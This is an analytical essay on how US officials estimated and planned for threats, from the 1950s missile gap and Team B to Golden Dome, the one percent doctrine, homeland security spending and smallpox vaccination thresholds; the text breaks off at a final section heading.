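When Strauss urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, he was guessing how far Soviet scientists had got. During the 1950s the American government made such guesses routinely. Its intelligence agencies forecast Soviet forces several years ahead in National Intelligence Estimates, which gave their agreed judgement and any dissents. The armed forces then cited these forecasts when they asked Congress for bombers, missiles and defences, so an analyst's cautious assumption could soon lead to a request for money.

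Raymond Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* why the assumptions tended to be cautious. Nobody asked directly whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, and analysts sometimes decided for themselves, favouring the worst case they found plausible. They reasoned that an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more protection than necessary.

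In an early example, the agencies projected between 1955 and 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and there was a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. CIA analysts corrected the forecast by 1958, after studying photographs of Soviet aircraft factories taken by U-2 spy planes.

### The missile gap

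In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, American analysts had expected the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. In December they changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast as many as 500 missiles by mid-1961. The CIA (1975) later traced the "missile gap" controversy to the December estimate.

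A month earlier, the Gaither report, written by a panel of outside experts, had warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The panel proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, at a time when the country spent roughly $40 billion a year on defence. It asked for both prevention and resilience. Part of the money would protect and enlarge the forces that deterred an attack, and more than half would go to lower-priority measures, chiefly a national system of fallout shelters. Eisenhower sped up some missile programmes but declined to build the shelters.

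The forecasts stayed high for almost four years. The figures in the table come from Garthoff's chapter and Howard Stoertz's review for the CIA (1970). Most of them are the top of a range.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
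| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force dissent | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in service | 4 in 1961 |

Satellites did most to settle whether the Soviet Union had ICBMs hidden across Siberia. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful CORONA spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but analysts had no definitive proof that there were none until a mission in late 1961. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and wait for a better one.

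The analysts had known that their evidence was poor. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note that separated what the agencies knew from what they were guessing. They had monitored Soviet tests and could describe the ICBM's range and warhead with some confidence. Their evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because defence planners needed figures and because they considered the ICBM the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

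Stoertz writes that the estimators refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as a sign that there was none. That was sensible while most of the Soviet Union was still unphotographed, but it also meant that a failure to find missiles could not lower the forecast. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, Air Force analysts concluded that the missile worked and that deployment was under way. Analysts at the CIA, Army and Navy thought, correctly, that the missile was having problems.

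A large Soviet force would justify the Air Force's bombers and the ICBMs it was acquiring, and the Air Force's forecasts were consistently the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made lower and more accurate ones. Institutional interest helps to explain who resisted correction longest, but it cannot explain everything, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and was also badly wrong. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, so they made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, although they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

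Politicians and journalists made a further error. As the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains, the supposed gap came from comparing the missiles that the United States had already planned with a speculative forecast of Soviet missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the very close election of 1960. In early 1961 his administration ordered more Polaris submarines and expanded production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM. It did not reverse these decisions when the September estimate showed no gap, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs.

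The episode shows how threat inflation can happen without anyone lying. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Here analysts gave a range because they were unsure, advocates quoted the top figure, and the public took it as a prediction. Garthoff adds that the estimators almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. If they were, an inflated estimate could lead the United States to build more, and the Soviet Union might respond by building the missiles analysts had feared.

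### Planning beyond the estimate

Even with better photographs, planners in the 1960s began to prepare for forces larger than the intelligence agencies expected. Under Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, the Pentagon tested its plans against a "greater-than-expected threat". Analysts assumed that a Soviet force much stronger than the likely one struck first, then calculated whether enough American warheads would survive and get through to deter such an attack. They did this because a new missile took years to develop, so if the Soviet Union did better than expected, the United States might not be able to catch up in time.

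One greater-than-expected threat was a nationwide Soviet missile defence. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that another network, which they called the Tallinn line, could also shoot down missiles. A natural counter was to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets, an arrangement called MIRV. The defender would then have to stop each warhead instead of a single missile. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970.

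The Soviet missile defence that American planners had feared never appeared. The Tallinn line was built to shoot down aircraft, the Moscow system stopped at 64 interceptors, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The United States kept its MIRVs, and a few years later the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its own larger missiles. American planners then began to worry that those warheads could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. In his 1975 book *Making the MIRV*, the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that officials had supported the programme for several reasons, including the wish to cover more targets without buying more missiles. The greater-than-expected threat therefore strengthened the case for MIRV, but it probably wasn't the only reason the programme went ahead.

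In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara defended planning for the worst plausible case, but admitted that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He argued that each government reacted to the other's precautions.

### How caution compounds

Planners can end up with an extreme threat even if none of their assumptions is extreme. Suppose that an analyst forecasts a rival's missile force by multiplying five quantities: the number of factories, the monthly output of each, the months of production, the share of missiles that pass inspection, and the share that go to launch sites instead of tests. To be careful, the analyst sets each quantity at a level that the truth would exceed only one time in ten. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them exceed those levels together is

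0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. A reviewer who checked the assumptions one at a time would find each of them only moderately cautious.

The total is less improbable than that, because the rival could reach the same number of missiles in other ways, such as by building very many factories with ordinary output. If the five quantities have equally wide bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, a common way to model quantities that multiply, the forecast total would be too low about one time in 480, still far less often than the one in ten that the analyst had in mind. If each cautious figure is one and a half times the middle one, the forecast is 7.6 times the central estimate. A total that the truth would exceed one time in ten is only about 2.5 times the central estimate.

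This calculation depends heavily on the five quantities being independent. If they all depend on whether the rival's leaders have ordered a crash programme, they will tend to be high together, and the chance that all five are high may be nearly one in ten. In the late 1950s the analysts' assumptions about Soviet missiles were linked in this way, since most of them followed from the belief that Moscow wanted as many ICBMs as it could get quickly. The best safeguard is to work out how the quantities are related and then add caution once, to the final figure. In the independent example, an analyst who wants a total with a one-in-ten chance of being too low would set each quantity at a level that the true value would exceed about 28% of the time.

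### Team B

Analysts who had overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s went on to underestimate them. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of Pentagon forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. Critics concluded that the CIA had become complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which teams of outsiders would write competing assessments using the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts.

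The team that became famous as Team B studied Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members accused CIA analysts of counting Soviet weapons while neglecting their purpose, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They argued that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

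Some of Team B's claims about hardware could later be checked. The team expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had about 235. The team also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines by means other than sound. Having found no evidence of one, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed it in some form. The missile-gap analysts had declined to treat missing evidence as reassuring, but Team B went further and treated it as a possible sign that the Soviet Union had succeeded. In the 2002 estimates on Iraq, American officials similarly inferred concealment from missing evidence.

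In 1989 CIA reviewers found that every major agency forecast from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B had therefore pressed for higher estimates when the official ones were already starting to be too high.

The argument about Soviet intentions is harder to settle. Warsaw Pact plans released after the Cold War show that Soviet commanders prepared to use many nuclear weapons in a European war, which supports Pipes's view of Soviet doctrine. But armies plan for wars their governments do not want, and the plans don't show that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war with the United States with acceptable losses. Several members of the team later served under Ronald Reagan, who came to office promising a large military build-up.

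### What a rival could do

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American attention turned to smaller states. In 1995 the intelligence agencies judged that no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. Supporters of missile defence in Congress thought this too relaxed and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. The commission reported in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could each become able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire that capability, and that for several of those years the US government might not know about the decision.

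Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts and made the commission look prescient. Congress declared in 1999 that the United States should deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

In their 1999 estimate, the intelligence agencies began giving prominence to what a country could build if it tried, alongside what it was likely to build. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, noticed two further changes. The agencies now counted a missile as a threat if it could reach any part of the United States, even the outer islands of Alaska and Hawaii, and they dated the threat from the missile's first possible test instead of its deployment. Each change made the threat appear closer even if no country had built a new missile. Some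 analysts objected in the estimate itself that so much attention to what countries "could" do gave implausible developments too much credence.

The forecasts were more accurate for North Korea than for Iran. The agencies had expected the United States to face a North Korean ICBM threat by 2015, and North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, so they were about two years early. They had thought that Iran could test one between 2005 and 2010 and would probably pose a threat by 2015. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran could develop a usable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to.

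The Rumsfeld Commission's own claim is difficult to test. Its five-year estimate started from a decision to build an ICBM, and outsiders do not know when, or whether, either government made that decision. North Korea first tested an ICBM nineteen years after the report, but someone defending the estimate can always reply that the decision came late. Saying only that a country "could" build a missile has the same weakness. It describes a capability, and a government must also judge how likely the threat is before comparing it with others.

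The cost of missile defence was also uncertain. *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reported that government estimates in April 2000 put the cost of a limited national system at up to five times the Pentagon's usual figure of $12.7 billion, partly because the new estimates covered more years and a larger system. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the first interceptors became operational in 2004.

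### The case for estimating high

North Korea provides the strongest argument for planning early. If the United States had waited until the 2017 missile test to start building defences, it would have had none against those missiles for several years. Planners should compare how long a response takes to build with how much warning they are likely to get. If building takes longer, waiting for proof leaves the country unprotected for a time, and the damage from one nuclear warhead could exceed the cost of many unnecessary interceptors.

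American analysts have also underestimated threats. They did so with the Soviet ICBMs of the late 1960s, and Garthoff lists Soviet uranium production and medium bombers as examples from the 1950s. An agency that lowered every forecast because of the missile gap would have been wrong in those cases.

These are good reasons to hedge, but they do not justify building the hedge into the forecast without saying so. Officials can get a central estimate, a high estimate and the likelihood of the high one, and then decide how much protection to buy. They can also spend on better information. In 1961, satellites improved American policy more than adding another few hundred missiles to the estimate of Soviet forces could have. Where warning time is short, a government can fund the slow early steps of a response, such as radar sites and prototypes, and delay mass production until the threat is clearer.

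### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger defence, now called Golden Dome. His order described missile and other aerial attack as "the most catastrophic threat facing the United States" (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T*). It called for protection against Russia and China as well as smaller states. The existing system has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

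The programme's aim has since narrowed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, announced in September 2026 that the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on US leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a plan under which the Pentagon would link existing weapons and sensors by 2028, then add newer technologies, including directed energy, by 2035.

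Trump first put the price of Golden Dome at $175 billion, and the Pentagon now gives $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its plans and has refused CBO's requests for briefings, so CBO costed its own design, which would roughly meet the president's order. Guetlein replied that CBO's analysts were "not estimating what I'm building". CBO suggested that the Pentagon's system may be smaller, or that other budgets may pay for some of it.

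Most of the money in the CBO design goes to interceptors in orbit, which are meant to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, before it can release warheads and decoys. To be close enough, they must fly in low orbits, where they circle the Earth quickly and spend most of their time too far from the launch sites to intercept anything. Air drag also pulls them down within about five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 of these satellites, at a cost of $743 billion over 20 years, to stop up to ten ICBMs launched almost together. That is 780 satellites and about $74 billion for each missile. Without the space layer, the total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

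Even the $1.2 trillion system could not stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack, so the share of damage averted in the break-even formula is small for the case the order invoked. The spending therefore has to be justified by protection against limited attacks. If such an attack would do $10 trillion of damage and the system would prevent all of it, the attack would have to be at least 12% likely over the 20 years for the system to break even. Existing interceptors and the threat of retaliation already provide some protection, which raises the threshold. A supporter could answer that the system would also discourage small attacks, which lowers the threshold, though nobody has measured by how much.

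By December 2026 money had become Golden Dome's most immediate problem. Congress provided about $24 billion in 2025. For 2027 the administration asked for $17 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority, and only $400 million in the regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that the effort would probably end without the additional money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators instead proposed $9.4 billion from the regular budget, which MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts at about $8.1 billion less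 than the administration wanted.

The technology is at an early stage. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026) reports that the first large tests, in 2026, checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies are competing to design the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein said in August that all twelve had passed the first milestone. But on 1 December Bloomberg reported, as relayed by VietNamNet's *SpaceX bị loại khỏi một phần quan trọng*, that SpaceX and two other firms had failed to meet its requirements and had lost their part in the interceptors' control software. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable, so the government could still stop before the largest expenses.

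### Whether rivals will build more

Critics fear that Golden Dome will increase the threat it is meant to counter. Russia and China warned in a joint statement in May 2025 that the project could set off an arms race, as Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) recounts. They worry that the United States might strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived. Moscow and Beijing could therefore feel threatened even by a defence too weak to stop a full attack, because it might still seem able to stop a weakened one.

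Russia and China have affordable ways to respond to Golden Dome. If the CBO design scales in proportion, a rival that can launch ten more missiles at once would force the United States to double the space layer, and the missiles would cost far less than the expansion. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, conclude that effective countermeasures are within easy reach of both countries. The history of MIRV also supports the critics, since the United States multiplied its warheads in response to a Soviet defence that was mostly imaginary. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

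Supporters reply that rivals are building missiles anyway. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that Russia, China and smaller states were already fielding missiles designed to evade or overwhelm American defences. China began its large expansion of missile silos years before Golden Dome existed. If those programmes would continue regardless, the United States gains little by limiting its defences. But an adversary that is already expanding its arsenal can still expand it faster. The CBO analysts reached no conclusion about the strategic effect because it depends on how capable an adversary believes the defence to be and how it chooses to respond.

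A recent Chinese test shows how hard it is to tell whether a country is reacting to a rival or pursuing its own plans. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to anonymous sources cited in The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Reuters, which broke the story, could not establish whether the projectile hit its target. The satellite had gone into orbit 14 months after Trump's order, so its designers had probably started work before then. The test nevertheless alarmed American officials. The head of Vantor, a company that sells satellite intelligence, said that China was moving fast in space and that the United States had to move faster.

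## American counterterrorism after September 2001: the one percent doctrine and smallpox vaccination

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, American officials had to judge what a few dozen people might be doing indoors. Satellites could not photograph this, as they had the Soviet missiles that forecasters tried to count in the 1950s. In November George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Vice President Dick Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the attacks. This account is from PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, an interview with the journalist Ron Suskind. Other accounts differ on details such as the number of scientists. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* mentions one, and South China Morning Post's *The One Percent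 Doctrine* mentions two.

Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said the country needed a new way of dealing with such events. According to Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney then proposed that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the weight of the evidence was not the issue.

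Tenet's memoir has a slightly different version of the remark, which the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart quote in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). In this version, a CIA analyst said that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon but that he could not promise it, and Cheney answered that with a 1% chance "you have to pursue it as if it were true". Two accounts make it likely that he said something of the kind, but the wording matters because pursuing a report can mean investigating it, which takes few resources, while treating it as a certainty when choosing a response can mean going to war.

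Cheney was right that a 1% chance can justify a large response. Mueller and Stewart take $5 trillion as an upper estimate of the damage from a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York. A 1% chance of that loss is an expected harm of $50 billion, so a government should be willing to spend up to that much to remove it. An official who ignored the report because it was probably false would have made a serious mistake. But if the explosion were certain, preventing it would be worth $5 trillion, so treating a 1% chance as a certainty exaggerates the value of a response a hundredfold. It also leaves out what the response would cost and whether it would work.

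The government's handling of the Pakistani report was closer to Tenet's version of the rule. Tenet flew to Islamabad to press President Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan detained the two scientists, and investigators found no sign that they had given al-Qaeda a weapon. Attacking Pakistan or helping bring down its government would have had its own worst case, in which the United States weakened control over an existing nuclear arsenal to remove a small chance of an al-Qaeda bomb.

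The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes the one percent doctrine as separating analysis from action and making suspicion alone enough to act on. If officials will respond the same way whether a danger is 1% or 60% likely, they have little reason to ask analysts which it is.

### The case for war in Iraq

Suskind claims that the doctrine drove the war in Iraq, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The One Percent Doctrine* singles out the alarm over Iraqi weapons as the doctrine's most glaring result. The claim is hard to prove because officials had several motives for the war and mostly thought it very likely that Iraq had banned weapons. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

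The low-probability reasoning applied to whether Iraq would give such weapons to terrorists, rather than to whether it had them. In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, President George W. Bush said that Iraq could decide on any given day to give them to terrorists. The same "could" standard had made missile threats look closer in the 1990s. Bush also said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

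In a letter to the Senate dated the same day, Tenet reported that the agencies judged that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. They thought Saddam Hussein would probably become much less restrained if he concluded that he could no longer deter an American invasion. On their assessment, then, invading Iraq would make an attack more likely.

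After the invasion of Iraq, American-led search teams found none of the weapons stockpiles that analysts had expected, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that analysts had based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. Errors could therefore compound, as they can when a missile forecaster multiplies several cautious guesses. Many analysts also read the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, as Team B had done with Soviet submarine detection.

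The calculation also left out the cost of the war. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director expected it to be $50 billion to $60 billion. Removing a 1% chance of a $5 trillion explosion would have been worth $50 billion, so an official who weighed expected harm against cost might have agreed with Cheney. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes later put the cost at $3 trillion, a disputed figure that includes decades of care for veterans. At $3 trillion, the war was worth fighting for this reason only if it removed a danger that was at least 60% likely. For the explosion to happen, Iraq would have had to build a bomb and give it to terrorists, who would then have had to smuggle it into Manhattan and set it off. Because the one percent doctrine ignored cost, it gave officials no reason to question the budget director's estimate.

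Besides its financial cost, the war killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined, according to Mueller and Stewart in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*.

### Mueller and Stewart's test of security spending

Fear of further attacks also drove spending at home, and Mueller and Stewart found that officials seldom asked how likely an attack was. The Department of Homeland Security often rated possible targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences, and up to 20 more for the likelihood of an attack. A target that no terrorist would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found the department's risk analysis inadequate for everything except natural disasters.

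Mueller and Stewart applied the break-even formula to the rise in spending since 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year: $50 billion in federal homeland security, $15 billion in intelligence and $10 billion in state and local spending. This figure excludes the wars, the time passengers lose in airport queues and spending by private firms. They assumed that the measures in place before September 2001, together with a more watchful public, would cut the risk by half, and that the new spending would cut it by a further 45 percentage points. They considered the 45-point estimate generous, since the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first.

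An attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010 might do $100 million of damage. Dividing the yearly cost of $75 billion by 45% of $100 million gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. That is how many attacks would have to be coming without the new spending, which would have to stop 45% of them, or 750. A later article by Mueller and Stewart, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), distinguished more clearly between these two numbers and raised the assumed effect of the new spending to 50%. The last column of the table is the yearly cost divided by the loss from one attack.

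| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | Attacks that would happen with no security at all | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | About 1 every 3 years |
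| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | About 1 every 7 years | About 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | $5 trillion | About 1 every 33 years | About 1 every 67 years |

In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States. These terrorists killed 19 Americans. Some plotters hoped to topple skyscrapers, but few could have done even $500 million of damage. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in homeland security spending as a whole had not been worth it.

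Mueller and Stewart did not condemn all counterterrorism spending. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that cuts the risk by 90%, it is worth the money as long as an attack on the scale of September 2001 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years, which some readers will find plausible. Hardened cockpit doors also seem to be worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost almost as much as the FBI's programme and, by their estimate, barely reduce the risk.

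### Deterrence, fear and extreme attacks

Critics reply that attacks are rare because the security works. The test allows for this by including attacks that terrorists were too discouraged to attempt among those the spending stopped, but nobody can count such deterred attacks. Mueller and Stewart doubt there were many, because few plots appeared in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place, and because a terrorist who gives up on a guarded airport can attack a shopping street. Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer with access to the secret files, said he had seen no significant plot that the government had foiled and kept quiet. By the end of 2017 the authorities had broken up 97 of 124 known plots. Mueller and Stewart guess that the plotters, if left alone, might have raised the yearly death toll from six to 12 or 18.

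The test leaves out what the United States did abroad. In late 2001 American forces and their allies destroyed al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan. Mueller and Stewart count neither the cost of that war nor the attacks it may have prevented, so the war may explain some of the calm they attribute to a shortage of terrorists.

Terrorism also does harm by frightening people. In *A Corrective That Goes Too Far?*, a reply to an earlier article by Mueller, Byman pointed out that people grieve more for someone who was murdered than for someone hit by a car. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting each death from terrorism at twice the usual value of $6 million to $7 million. Doubling the value would raise the estimated loss from the attacks of September 2001 by only a tenth, because deaths account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion total. For an attack like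 Fort Hood, where nearly all the loss is death and injury, it would at most halve the number of attacks that the spending has to stop, from 750 a year to 375.

A price per death may not capture all the harm from terrorism. BloombergQuint's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is* relays the argument that deaths in bathrooms could multiply by 50 without threatening civil order, while deaths from terrorism could not. Mueller and Stewart answer that the Fort Hood shooting caused little public fear, and that officials should not give in to public emotion when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. However, a single shooting is weak evidence of how people would react to a long series of them.

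The BloombergQuint article also objects that terrorism is fat-tailed, so a few huge attacks matter more than the average and past years are a poor guide. Mueller and Stewart point to failed forecasts of huge attacks. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was more likely than not within ten years. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next eleven years without one would have been about 9%.

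But the spending breaks even at a 3% annual chance of a nuclear attack on Manhattan, and at that rate seventeen years without an attack would be more likely than not. The absence of an attack over that period is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate but only weak evidence against a 3% one.

Mueller and Stewart have a better answer, similar to Nordhaus's argument that a government needs to know how much each measure changes the worst outcomes. Anyone who fears a nuclear bomb in New York should pay to keep nuclear material out of terrorists' hands. The enormous cost of such an attack is no reason to buy bollards and body scanners, which would do almost nothing to stop it. A contagious disease, which their table leaves out, could also do damage on this scale. For one such disease, smallpox, the government had a vaccine that protected people directly.

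### Vaccinating before an attack or after it

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so by 2001 most younger Americans had no protection. Only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia officially kept the virus. But the Soviet Union had once produced it as a weapon, and American officials feared that other countries had obtained samples. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that there was an even chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox.

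The vaccine contains a live virus related to the one that causes smallpox. In the 1960s it killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, and it made many more seriously ill. That risk is tiny compared with the danger of a smallpox outbreak, but it is hard to accept when nobody has the disease.

The vaccine also works if given within a few days of exposure, so vaccination can wait until an outbreak begins. Health workers can then isolate the first patients and find and vaccinate the people around them. This "ring vaccination" had helped eradicate smallpox. Marcus (2002), in *Study Urges Mass Inoculation Against Smallpox*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, preferred it because officials thought the dangers of mass vaccination outweighed the odds of an attack.

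The study in Marcus's headline challenged that choice. The modellers imagined an attack on a large city and compared immediate mass vaccination with ring vaccination, followed by mass vaccination if that failed. Immediate mass vaccination prevented about 4,100 more deaths in the model, according to HealthDay's *Study*, a report on the rival models. The modellers had assumed that anyone in the city was equally likely to infect anyone else, which makes contacts hard to trace. Another group then modelled people who mix mainly in households, schools and workplaces, and found that targeted vaccination did much better.

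Some researchers favored vaccinating some people before an attack and others after it. In the University of Michigan's *Targeted smallpox vaccination is best, but data still lacking* (2002), the epidemiologist Jim Koopman recommends a low level of vaccination before an attack and targeted vaccination after one. *Toward a Containment Strategy for Smallpox Bioterror*, a Brookings Institution monograph based on a simulation of individual people in a county, also proposes a "hybrid" of advance and reactive measures. Neither proposal settles how many people to vaccinate in advance, which depends on how likely an attack is.

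### The model by Bozzette and colleagues

In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Bozzette, Boer, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2003) compared the deaths that each vaccination policy would prevent with the deaths that the vaccine would cause. They modeled six scenarios, from a hoax to a large attack through airports. They based the spread of the disease on outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, and included chance, since a patient may infect nobody or a whole ward.

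Bozzette and colleagues estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country in advance would kill 25 people. Vaccinating the public as well would raise the number to 482. Whether these deaths would be worth accepting depends on the attack, and the scenarios in the table differ widely. Bozzette and colleagues calculated the 22% and 0.2% thresholds. The other entries are the vaccine deaths divided by all the deaths in the scenario. They are minimums because they assume that advance vaccination would save everyone.

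| Scenario | Deaths if health workers only isolate patients and vaccinate contacts | Probability above which vaccinating health workers in advance saves lives | The same for health workers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a laboratory | 7 | Never | Never |
| Infected attackers spread the disease | 19 | Never | Never |
| Attack on a building | 300 | 22% | Never |
| Smaller airport attack | 2,735 | At least 0.9% | At least 18% |
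| Larger airport attack | 54,728 | 0.2% | At least 0.9% |

This is the break-even formula with lives in place of dollars. A threshold of 22% means that vaccinating health workers in advance would save about 114 of the 300 people who would otherwise die in the building attack, since 25 divided by 114 is 0.22. In the larger airport attack, it would save roughly 12,500. Health workers are a small part of the population, but they would be among the first to meet infectious patients and could then infect others in their hospitals.

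Vaccinating the public in advance is much harder to justify. Once health workers have the vaccine, vaccinating everyone else would cause another 457 deaths and could save at most about 42,000 people, even in the larger airport attack. Even if it saved all of them, the attack would have to be more than 1% likely for the campaign to save more lives than it took. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that vaccinating the public in advance made sense only if a national attack or several attacks were likely. They also found that vaccinating everyone in the affected region after an attack would add little to isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts, if the isolation worked.

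Officials could have applied these thresholds to the intelligence agencies' estimate for Iraq. Suppose that Iraq was the only possible attacker and had a 50% chance of having the virus. Vaccinating health workers would then save lives on average if Iraq, given that it had the virus, had more than a 0.4% chance of launching the larger airport attack. If officials expected only an attack on a building, that chance would have to exceed 44%. They therefore needed to judge what kind of attack was likely as well as whether Iraq had smallpox. Cheney's rule would not have helped, because a government that treated the larger attack as certain would have vaccinated the whole public.

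Not everyone accepted the case for vaccinating even health workers on a large scale. Thomas Mack, an epidemiologist who had studied Europe's smallpox outbreaks, favoured vaccinating after an attack. The model also assumes that terrorists could spread the virus effectively, which no one could test.

### The campaign of 2003

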